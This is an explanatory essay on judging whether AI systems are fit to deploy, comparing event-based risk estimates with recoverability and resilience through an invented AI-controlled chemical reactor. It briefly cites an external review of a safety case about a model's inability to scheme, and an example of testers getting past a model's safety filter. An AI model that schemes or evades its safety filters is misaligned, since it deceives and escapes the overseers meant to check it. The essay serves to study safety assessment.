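# Recoverability and resilience compared with event-based risk assessment as criteria for deploying AI systems

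## What event-based risk, recoverability and resilience mean

Before an organisation deploys an AI system, an assessor from the operator, an outside consultancy or a regulator must decide whether it is suitable for the job. In an event-based risk assessment, the assessor judges how likely the system is to cause harm by listing hazardous events and estimating the probability and severity of each. An assessor who relies on recovery instead assumes that something will eventually fail, and examines what happens next and whether the system and the people running it can recover. Either way, the conclusion goes into a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

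Regulators have not settled how the two approaches fit together. The safety consultancy Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) advised Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation to explore whether to base its decisions about AI on the risk of each system, a broader view of benefits and drawbacks, or "alternative approaches to determine suitability based on recoverability and resilience", but did not recommend one. Recoverability and resilience are appealing partly because failure rates for AI are hard to estimate, though people disagree about how much weight recovery deserves.

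### Risk and hazard

Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences, so neither figure is enough to assess it alone. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American infrastructure, contrasts a bank with an electric or water utility. A model failure at the bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at the utility might cut off power or water. Even if the two systems failed equally often, their risks would be very different.

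The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them and add up the results. If event 1 has probability p₁ in a given year and does harm s₁, event 2 has probability p₂ and does harm s₂, and so on, the total risk for the year is

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

This sum is the expected loss. For someone who cycles to work, a 1 in 10 chance of a £100 repair adds £10 to the total, and so does a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that costs £1 million. Hardly anyone would regard these risks as equivalent, so an assessor who worries about rare disasters has to look at probability and severity separately as well as at the total.

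A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. Worn bicycle brake pads are a hazard. A cyclist may ride on them for months without an accident, until a car pulls out on a wet road. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same idea to advanced AI models. In STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts examine each control action in a system for ways it could become unsafe. An unsafe action can lead to a hazard, which can lead to a loss. Where recovery is possible, it usually has to happen before the loss.

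### Robustness, recoverability and resilience

Robustness is the ability to keep performing under disturbance without failing. A puncture-resistant tyre is robust because it can roll over broken glass without the rider having to do anything.

Recoverability is how reliably and quickly a system and its operators can return to an acceptable state after a failure. An ordinary bicycle tyre will go flat on broken glass, but a rider with a spare tube and a pump can be moving again in ten minutes. The definition includes the operators because recovery also depends on their skills, such as knowing how to change a tube.

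Resilience is a wider idea. It is the ability to keep an essential function going through disturbances, including unforeseen ones, and to restore and adapt it afterwards. For the cyclist, the essential function is getting to work, and the bicycle is only one way of doing it. Someone who catches a bus when a flood closes the cycle path, and then works out a second route for next time, is resilient whatever the condition of the tyres. In the working definition from Hollnagel's *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2009), a resilient system can adjust "prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances". This would also cover a commuter who sees the flood warning and leaves the bicycle at home.

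Engineers draw the boundaries between these terms in different places. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) treats robustness, recoverability, adaptability and survivability as parts of resilience. It calls a system "recoverable" only if it can come back after its performance has dropped below the minimum that its users require. If performance drops but stays above that minimum, the paper uses the term "survivability". An assessor of AI systems can usually do without this distinction, so recoverability covers both cases below. The paper's measures are more useful to an assessor, and include how far performance drops, how long the system takes to collapse and how long it takes to recover. A slower collapse is better because it leaves more time to act.

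Wang and colleagues also separate resilience from reliability, the probability that a system keeps working as intended for a given period. Reliability is a statistic over many runs, while resilience, in their account, describes whether performance recovers after it falls within a single run. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a radio link is reliable if it delivers all but one in 100,000 packets of data on time, and resilient if it detects a lost packet and sends it again.

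An assessor estimates risk by counting failures across many runs, but judges recoverability by following a failure from start to end. Recoverability also involves probability, because "how surely" a system recovers is the probability that it recovers once a failure has happened.

Fault tolerance is another concept closely related to resilience. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), which covers AI on local devices such as sensors and gateways, limits fault tolerance to failure modes that designers have defined in advance. On this account, a resilient system must also cope with uncertain and changing conditions, and with deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

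An AI system can be robust but recover poorly, or the reverse. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes two case studies of AI agents that learn by trial and error to work together. Some agents recovered well from a variety of starting states, including states that followed an attack, but failed under continuing outside forces or noisy observations. Others performed reliably under constant noise but could not recover from an unusual starting state, often because they had encountered few such states in training. An assessor who watches a model handle noisy data for a week therefore learns something about its robustness, but perhaps very little about how it will behave once something has disrupted its normal operation.

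### Woods's four senses of resilience

David Woods, an emeritus professor at Ohio State University, is a leading figure in resilience engineering, the branch of safety research that studies how complex systems cope with surprise. His *Four concepts for resilience* (2015) groups the many technical uses of "resilience" into four concepts. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* illustrates each with a power grid.

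| Sense | Meaning | Power-grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a disruption | Repair crews that can quickly reach and fix failed equipment |
| Robustness | Withstanding anticipated disturbances | Composite poles that keep power lines standing through a disaster |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to keep working when a surprise pushes the system past its limits | Backup generators, useful in a blackout but a poor long-term supply |
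| Sustained adaptability | Remaining able to adapt to new surprises as conditions change | Microgrids, small local grids that can support new functions |

Increasing one kind of resilience can reduce another. Eisenberg points out that composite poles are more robust than wooden ones, but that they cost more and make it harder to rebound.

Woods's own work centres on graceful extensibility. Its opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system beyond the range it can handle. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that nobody knows exactly where the edge of that range lies, that it moves, and that the people responsible tend to be overconfident about it. He adds that events beyond the edge are surprises relative to the model of the system and "not simply a matter of expected frequency or probability". This implies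 that an event-based assessment will leave out some of the events that matter, which is worse than listing them with too low a probability.

Which of the four can an assessor test before deployment? Woods does not sort them that way, but his definitions suggest an answer.

Rebound is the easiest to test. The assessor can break something on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, and time how long the system and its operators take to notice and fix it. The assessor can also test robustness against any disturbance they can name and reproduce, but the result may not hold for other disturbances.

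Graceful extensibility is hard to test because assessors cannot surprise themselves with a test they designed. The test can still surprise the operators and the AI, so an unannounced drill with an odd combination of faults has some value. Woods also offers an indirect measure he calls saturation, which is how much of a system's capacity to respond is already in use. For example, an operator busy with six alarms has little attention left for a seventh. An assessor can measure spare capacity without knowing what the next surprise will be, although having plenty of it does not guarantee that people will use it well.

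Sustained adaptability develops over years, so no test before launch can establish it. An assessor can look for signs of it in how an organisation treats its failures. Woods describes operators of critical digital infrastructure who accept small failures even during important periods, review each one without blaming anybody and then change how they run the system. These practices are decent evidence of an organisation's habits, but they provide little evidence of how a particular AI system will behave in five years.

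Rebound and robustness are the senses of resilience that an assessor can quantify, and recoverability as defined above is close to rebound. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, argues that people too often treat resilience as something a system has, when the word refers to capabilities for future action. If he is right, a successful recovery test is evidence of what the system and its operators could do on the day of the test, and the result may not hold once the staffing or software version changes.

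### What "AI resilience" refers to

The phrase "AI resilience" spread quickly in 2026 without acquiring a settled meaning. More than 50 experts gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, and they did not entirely agree. Backup teams use the phrase to mean restoring a system after an AI agent has corrupted or deleted something. Infrastructure teams use it to mean not being tied to a single model's outages and prices, and governance teams use it to mean proof for regulators. Several of the people quoted work for companies that sell security or recovery products, which may partly explain the different definitions.

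Other writers use "resilience" much more broadly. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, uses it for an OpenAI Foundation programme that covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. RAND (2026) proposes resilience as the central goal of public policy on AI. Pendleton and colleagues are concerned with infrastructure that has come to depend on AI.

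A deployment decision needs a narrower sense of resilience, namely the ability of one AI system, its operators and its fallback, taken together, to keep their essential function going. The fallback is the simpler system, manual procedure or safe state that takes over when the AI fails or its operators stop trusting it. Among recent uses of the term, the closest match is in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025) from SERC, an American systems-engineering research centre. The framework aims to help people plan tests of AI-enabled systems for "operational resilience". Whether a whole society could absorb the failures of AI is a separate question that testing a single controller cannot answer.

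### The reactor example

An invented example allows the two approaches to be compared on the same figures. A chemical plant runs 500 batches a year in a reactor, and an AI controller sets the cooling. If the controller chooses a wrong setting, the reactor overheats, which causes damage after 12 minutes unless someone or something corrects the setting first. The owner accepts at most one damaging overheating in 100 years. In a real plant, the time before damage would vary from batch to batch, and several things could go wrong at once.

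In this example the hazard is a reactor with too little cooling, and the harm is the damage that follows if the cooling stays too low. The 12 minutes are the time budget, the time between a failure and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. A wrong setting that the plant does not detect and correct within those 12 minutes is an unrecovered failure. One way to correct a wrong setting is a takeover, in which control passes from the AI to a human operator.

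The controller fits a category that Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) calls "limited control". The AI acts without asking permission, but only on something narrow, such as the flow rate through a pipe, and an operator can step in or veto the action. Adelard thinks an assessor may be able to list the ways such a system can fail with some confidence, for instance by producing a value that is too high or too low. Predicting when it will fail is much harder, because a small change in the inputs can produce a large and unexpected change in the output.

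The time budget starts when the setting goes wrong, which may be well before anyone notices. Adelard's route map separates failures that a monitor or an operator would easily spot from failures that are plausible but wrong, which can stay hidden until they start to harm other parts of the plant. If the controller shut off the cooling completely, an operator would probably notice at once. But a setting slightly too low for that day's ingredients would look normal, and several of the 12 minutes might pass before the temperature looked abnormal. The controller might also get worse over months while still responding on time, which is called silent degradation. An alarm offers little protection if it reads the same temperature sensor as the controller, because a fault in that sensor could both cause the controller to choose the wrong setting and keep the alarm from sounding. Engineers call this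 a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and the safeguard meant to catch its errors.

The owner's limit counts damaging overheatings, not wrong settings that someone corrects in time. The plant could stay within the limit if its controller almost never chooses a wrong setting, or if the controller errs more often but the plant nearly always corrects the error in time. To tell which is the case, the assessor needs to know how often the controller chooses a wrong setting and how often the plant fails to correct one within 12 minutes.

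## Estimating the probability and severity of failures

An event-based assessment tries to quantify both the probability and the severity of failures. Engineers call the fully numerical version probabilistic risk assessment. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and other industries. In a nuclear plant, analysts estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage the reactor core, which helps engineers decide where an extra safeguard would help most.

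### The procedure applied to the reactor

The assessor starts with the plant, because the danger a controller poses depends on what it controls. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe how engineers of critical systems such as flight controls write down how the environment behaves and what the system should do in it, then look for circumstances in which the two together could cause harm. For the reactor, the assessor needs to know how much heat each recipe gives off, how the temperature sensors fail and how many people staff the control room at night.

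The next step is to identify the hazards. Too little cooling is an obvious hazard. Too much cooling can also be dangerous in some reactions, because unreacted ingredients build up and then react all at once. A takeover adds other hazards, such as an operator and the controller adjusting the same valve.

For each hazard the assessor draws an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever something either works or fails. Here it starts when the controller chooses a wrong setting. The temperature alarm either sounds or stays silent. If it sounds, the operator either corrects the setting within 12 minutes or does not. Assuming that nobody notices the error without the alarm, two of the three paths end in damage. (A fault tree runs the other way, from the damage back to whatever could have caused it.)

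The assessor then estimates how often the first event happens and how probable each branch is. Suppose, purely to show the arithmetic, that the controller chooses a wrong setting once a year, that the alarm stays silent 1 time in 10, and that an operator who hears it acts too late 1 time in 10. The expected number of damaging overheatings a year is

1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19

or about one every five years.

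Each path that ends in damage also needs a severity grade. The owner's limit applies equally to all damaging overheating, but a fuller assessment would distinguish a spoiled batch from a burst vessel, since an owner might accept a spoiled batch every few years but would never accept a burst vessel.

The owner's limit is 0.01 damaging overheatings a year. On these figures, the expected number is 19 times that limit, so the assessor has to find a way to reduce the risk. One option is an emergency cooling valve that opens by itself when the reactor gets too hot. If the valve fails 1 time in 50, the expected number drops to 0.0038 a year, which is within the limit.

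That multiplication is valid only if the valve and the alarm fail independently. If a faulty temperature sensor keeps the alarm silent, and the valve reads the same sensor, the valve will also fail to open. The total is then about 0.1 a year, ten times the limit, even though the valve itself is as reliable as before.

A safeguard can also create hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system for an aircraft's electronics bay, which can itself fail in ways that engineers must consider. The reactor's new valve might open when it should not and overcool a batch. Assessors therefore need to repeat the assessment after adding a safeguard. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) recommends that they recalculate the risk after each set of changes until no unacceptable risk remains.

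### Risk matrices, integrity levels and aviation's target

Many assessors lack figures precise enough for this arithmetic, so they use a risk matrix, a grid of frequency against severity. Khlaaf's version, which comes from an American military standard, has five grades of frequency, from "frequent" to "improbable", and four of severity. The assessor places each hazard in a cell, which determines how urgently someone must deal with the hazard.

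A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to discuss, but each cell can cover a very wide range. In Khlaaf's example, "occasional" covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. An assessor who applied that grade to the reactor's yearly figures would put a plant with 0.002 damaging overheatings a year, comfortably within the owner's limit, in the same cell as one with 0.09, which is nine times the limit.

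A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependable a particular safeguard has to be. The international standard IEC 61508 has four levels. A safeguard that acts only when needed, like the emergency valve, meets SIL 1 if it fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 safeguard fails between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times. The reactor was 19 times over its target, so its valve must fail less than 1 time in 19, which puts it in SIL 1.

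Engineers can check this against measured failure rates for a mechanical valve, but mostly not for software. Khlaaf explains that software developers therefore use more rigorous design and checking methods at each higher level. A software SIL is thus largely evidence of how carefully people built the program, and only indirectly of how often it fails.

Carmakers use a related scale that combines the severity of a harm, people's exposure to it and its controllability, which is how well someone could still prevent the harm once things start to go wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) used this scale to judge how rigorous Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to be, because the company had not published such an analysis. An event-based method that includes controllability can give some credit for recovery, but only as one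 of three grades, and that grade is usually assigned by judgement.

The best-known numerical target comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the same requirement in words: "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". Such a strict target is reasonable because a fleet flies so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at this rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Aviation rules also forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe.

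No calculation can produce the target level of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby describe tolerable risk as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They mention a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. People living near the reactor might have chosen a different limit from the one its owner chose.

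### What a faultless trial proves

The event tree above uses an assumed rate of one wrong setting a year. Checking that figure by running the controller and counting its errors takes far longer than most people expect.

The basic model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) assumes that each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others. The probability of getting through n inputs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

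Now suppose that the plant runs n trial batches and the controller makes no mistakes. A very high p is no longer plausible, because a clean run would have been too lucky. By the usual convention, the assessor rules out any p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value left, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

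p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the reactor, which runs 500 batches a year.

| Batches without a wrong setting | Upper bound per batch | Wrong settings a year at that rate | Duration of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 15 | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 1.5 | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.15 | 20 years |
| 150,000 | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 300 years |

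After two years and 1,000 faultless batches, the controller may still choose a wrong setting an average of 1.5 times a year. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but we cannot tell from the trial whether the controller is superb or will err within months.

The last row shows what it would take to prove by trials alone that the controller meets the owner's limit, without counting on anyone to correct a wrong setting. The limit works out at one in 50,000 batches, so the plant would need 150,000 faultless batches, or 300 years of production. Many good controllers would fail such a trial. One that exactly met the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing, and even one ten times better would fail about a quarter of the time.

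Aviation's target is even harder to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to test whether developers could meet the ten-hour flight target faster by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in test data from a command and control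 system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to find and improves reliability less.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The problem is probably worse for an AI controller, because retraining it to fix one error can change its behaviour on inputs it used to handle well. An assessor therefore has little reason to keep counting faultless batches from before the retraining.

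The reactor has one advantage over an aircraft. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly, if they can test it much faster than it runs. A computer that simulated one batch a minute would get through 150,000 batches in about 104 days. But the test inputs must be statistically representative of real operation, as Littlewood and Strigini emphasise, and a simulator contains only the recipes, sensor faults and weather that its builders thought of. The simulated batches provide no evidence about what happens when a supplier delivers a mislabelled drum unless the builders included mislabelled drums, in roughly the right proportion.

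Simulation therefore avoids a 300-year wait but makes the estimate depend on the simulator's accuracy, which is worthwhile if engineers can check the simulator against real batches. The other branches of the event tree are easier to test because the plant can stage wrong settings in drills. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification for complex software are "relatively modest". Standards do not fully reflect this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

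### Why the estimates are harder for AI

The rule of three assumes that the failure probability p stays the same. Butler and Finelli warn that if p changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing. An AI controller's inputs can shift with the seasons, the supplier or the age of a sensor. Suppose only 50 of the reactor's 1,000 trial batches ran in very hot weather. The upper bound for hot days is 3/50, or 0.06 per batch, which is 20 times the bound of 0.003 for the whole trial. A summer with more hot days than usual would make the whole trial less relevant.

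Engineers of conventional systems can often calculate a system's failure rate from those of its parts instead of testing the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where analysts combine the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers. They point out that a neural network does not divide into parts like these, and that its behaviour may change with every update.

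Khlaaf goes further and argues that the approach comes from hardware engineering and does not suit software. Hardware fails at random as parts wear out, so it makes sense to measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from design flaws and recur whenever the same conditions do. In Khlaaf's view, measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover those flaws. Developers of ordinary safety-critical software rely instead on rigorous design, analysis and testing, but many of those methods do not work for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf calls estimating AI failure probabilities an open problem and offers no solution.

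The distinction between random and systematic failures is important, but systematic failures can still have a meaningful failure rate. Butler and Finelli also accept that a program is either right or wrong on a given input. They use probabilities because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If the controller always errs when a certain recipe runs on a hot day, its failure rate is how often that recipe runs on a hot day. Khlaaf's argument does show that this rate belongs to the controller and its surroundings together, so an assessor cannot use a figure from one plant at another, or even at the same plant after the recipes change.

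Khlaaf's main proposal, which fits this reading well, is to define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. Engineers first developed the concept for self-driving cars. The reactor's domain might list six recipes, a range of cooling-water temperatures and a minimum number of working sensors. Within a narrow domain, trials are more representative and the list of hazards is shorter, but somebody still has to notice when the plant has left the domain.

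Even excellent estimates cover only the events that assessors have listed. Aviation has more practice than almost any other industry at listing such events, but it still makes mistakes at this step. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build the system to its specification. The failures arose earlier, when engineers decided what could go wrong and what the system had to do about it. Before the fatal 737 MAX crashes, this process had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was a known type of part in a well-understood machine. Assessors of AI systems have much less experience, so they probably leave out at least as many events.

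### Leveson's objection to chains of events

MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, doubts that a longer list would solve the problem. She argues that accidents involve the whole organisation around a machine, and that a chain of events cannot describe them adequately. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI.

One of these lessons is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The reactor's controller could follow its specification perfectly in every batch and still overheat the reactor if the specification contained the wrong heat output for one recipe. Conversely, an erratic controller could be safe if the pipework guaranteed a minimum flow of coolant whatever the controller did.

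Leveson argues that event chains draw attention to broken parts and operator errors, and away from the conditions that made those failures likely. Suppose the reactor's owner cuts the night shift, postpones sensor maintenance and schedules more batches. These decisions aren't branches in the event tree, but together they make wrong settings more frequent, alarms less reliable and operators slower. An assessor who estimated the probability of each branch separately, from last year's records, would miss that all these problems had worsened at once.

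Dobbe's example is a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla's first statement described a short chain of events in which neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, so neither braked. American accident investigators found that the design had allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods, and that the system could not identify a crossing lorry. An event tree with one branch for the software and another for the driver would probably have treated the driver as an independent safeguard, even though the automation had weakened that safeguard.

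Leveson instead proposes specifying the states a system must never enter and then examining what keeps it out of them. Dobbe lists four things any controller needs for this: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it behaves. For the reactor, an assessor would ask whether the cooling valve can deliver enough flow, whether the temperature reading is right, and whether the controller's model matches today's ingredients. The assessor can find a weakness this way without having to guess its probability.

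An analysis of constraints also doesn't give the owner a number. It may show that the temperature reading is a weak point, but not whether damaging overheating will happen once every 100 years or once every ten, or whether a second sensor is worth its cost. A careful probabilistic analyst can also model some of the dependencies Leveson has in mind, as the shared-sensor calculation above does in a small way. Her objection is more persuasive as a reason to search for hazards differently before estimating anything than as a reason to give up estimates, because the owner's decision will imply an estimate anyway.

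### Estimating in orders of magnitude

Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They agree that the usual calculations of time between failures are insufficient for modern AI, and that nobody can list every way it might cause harm. They therefore propose estimating in wide bands, each covering a factor of ten, and recording the reasoning behind every estimate. They designed the method for general-purpose AI models and society-wide harms, so some of it is on far too large a scale for a reactor, but the same logic applies.

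1. The assessors record which version of the system they are judging, over what period and under what assumptions, and choose how detailed the assessment will be.
2. They work through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from the system doing something too well as well as harm from its mistakes.
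3. They turn the most serious possibilities into scenarios, tracing each one forwards from the system to the harm or backwards from the harm to its causes.
4. They grade the severity of each outcome on six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths.
5. They break the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and combine them. The result goes into a band such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.
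6. They look up the two grades in a matrix, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9. If members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, revise their estimates and then keep the highest. The final report shows the highest risk level in each category, because an average could hide a serious scenario among mild ones.

In the fifth step, test results can replace some of the guesswork. Wisakanto and colleagues imagine testers who get past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts. Suppose the assessors also think there is a 1 in 10 chance of a serious attempt this year, and a 1 in 100 chance that a successful one will cause harm of a given severity. The combined probability is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.0003, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The method's greatest practical benefit may be that anyone who disagrees can see which of the three figures to dispute.

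Wide bands do not remove the errors in the individual steps. If four estimates are each too low by a factor of three, the product is too low by a factor of 81, or almost two bands. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but a team with a shared blind spot will tend to err in the same direction. The matrix also loses information, because its lowest severity column assigns the same risk level to an event with a 1 in 2 chance as to one with a 1 in 90 chance. The scale has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so a probability of 1 in a billion has no place on it.

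Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge other limits. People are bad at telling low probabilities apart, there is often no way to check an estimate for something that has never happened, and a second team might not reproduce the first team's results. Assessors may also anchor on the examples in the method's tables. The spreadsheet that implements the method was still in early user testing when they described it, so its consistency in practice remains to be shown. They present the method as one source of evidence among several and do not claim that it can guarantee safety.

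Within those limits, the method can help an assessor compare two versions of a system, find the step that contributes most to a risk, or decide that a possible catastrophe deserves attention even though its probability is very uncertain. It is much less suited to showing that a system meets a strict numerical threshold.

The reactor owner's limit of 1 in 100 a year lies exactly on the boundary between two bands, so a well-supported band would be precise enough to show whether the reactor meets it. But 1,000 faultless batches support only an upper bound of 1.5 wrong settings a year, which is 150 times the limit. Experts could still estimate a rate below the limit, but to support that estimate with evidence, the assessor would need a simulator that engineers had checked against real batches, a long record from very similar controllers, or good reason to believe that the plant will correct nearly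 all of the wrong settings in time.

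## Deciding how much weight recovery should carry

The reactor's owner cannot prove by trials alone that the controller rarely errs, so the case for deploying the controller must rest largely on the plant's ability to correct errors in time. People disagree about whether this is an acceptable way to judge a dangerous system. The argument goes back at least to the 1970s, when it was often about nuclear power stations.

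### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies for safety: anticipation, which means preventing harm, and resilience, which means overcoming unexpected difficulties after they arise. Four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky objected in *Trial Without Error* (1979) to the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error. The steam engine would never have met that standard. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by learning what goes wrong, so a society that permits fewer trials leaves more errors uncorrected.

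Wildavsky also argued that possible accidents vastly outnumber those that have happened, so trying to prevent them all would use up the resources people need to respond to the ones they miss. The reactor's owner could make this mistake by spending the whole safety budget on testing the controller, leaving nothing to train operators to cool the reactor by hand.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed these ideas into a general theory in which resilience is usually the better strategy. Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) reports that Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. The reactor meets only the second condition. Its operators know that a hot reactor needs more cooling, but nobody can predict which batch the controller will get wrong. Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety* similarly suggests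 that prevention suits familiar technology, while a general ability to respond may be a better use of resources for unfamiliar technology.

Wildavsky argued partly from history that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, because societies have become safer even as they keep introducing new hazards. Short countered that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists discovered only recently. Better monitoring of public health also helped people live longer, and it might never have happened if governments had not tried to anticipate harm. The historical record therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from trial and error.

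Even Wildavsky did not want to rely on resilience alone. In a 1979 letter, he conceded that "leaving everything to resilience would overload capability for response", and proposed guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they come. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover if it were so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Working out which events are the most likely and the most dangerous still takes an event-based assessment.

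### Planning for events that nobody has listed

Park, Seager and colleagues (2013) base a more recent case for resilience on disasters that overwhelmed careful plans. *Integrating Risk and Resilience Approaches to Catastrophe Management in Engineering Systems* cites the Fukushima nuclear accident, Hurricane Katrina and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as reasons for the renewed interest in resilience, and is mainly concerned with complex systems in which one failure sets off others.

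Linkov, Trump and Fox-Lent (2016), in *Resilience*, explain that traditional risk assessors look for a vulnerable component and strengthen it against the events on a list, while resilience analysts aim for a "soft landing", in which the system loses some function but soon regains it. They also object that risk assessors often dismiss improbable events as not worth spending money on, even when the consequences would be severe. Preparing to restore a function does not require predicting what will interrupt it. The reactor's manual cooling valve would help after a controller error, a botched software update or a cyberattack, even if the plant had not estimated the probability of any of them.

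Hollnagel and Woods, the two best-known advocates of resilience engineering, hold a similar view. Refining the probabilities in the assessors' model will not help with the surprises that Woods says the model doesn't cover.

Linkov and colleagues acknowledge that methods for measuring resilience are less mature than those for measuring risk, and that poor data will undermine either kind of analysis. They also say that anyone who assesses resilience must specify "the resilience of what, to what, and for whom". Specifying "to what" means naming disruptions, which makes it hard to do without a list of events.

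Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, focuses on this difficulty. In *The Call for a Shift from Risk to Resilience*, Aven (2019) argues that the call for this shift makes sense only as a plea to give resilience more weight, and that replacing risk analysis would be a mistake. In *The Importance of Resilience-Based Strategies in Risk Analysis, and Vice Versa*, Aven and Thekdi (2018) describe a system that copes well with one type of event and badly with another, where the first is about a million times as likely. An expensive improvement would make the system much more resilient to the second event but hardly change the overall risk. The improvement might still be worthwhile, but deciding that on a limited budget requires some idea of how likely each event is.

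The same problem affects any measured recovery rate. Suppose the reactor's operators correct 99.9% of obvious errors but only 10% of subtle ones. If 1 error in 100 is subtle, they fail to correct about 1% of all errors. If 1 in 10 is subtle, the same operators with the same equipment fail to correct about 9%. An assessor who tested only obvious errors would report a failure rate of 0.1% in both cases. To judge recovery, the assessor has to know roughly what mix of failures to expect.

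Aven and Thekdi concede that an organisation can add backup equipment without assessing specific events, and that resilience is especially useful when nobody can produce reliable probabilities. In such cases they recommend a broad, mostly qualitative assessment, in which assessors record what they know, how strong the evidence is and where surprises might come from. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on accidents that arise from rare combinations of events, likewise places more value on doing a probabilistic assessment several times than on the numbers it produces.

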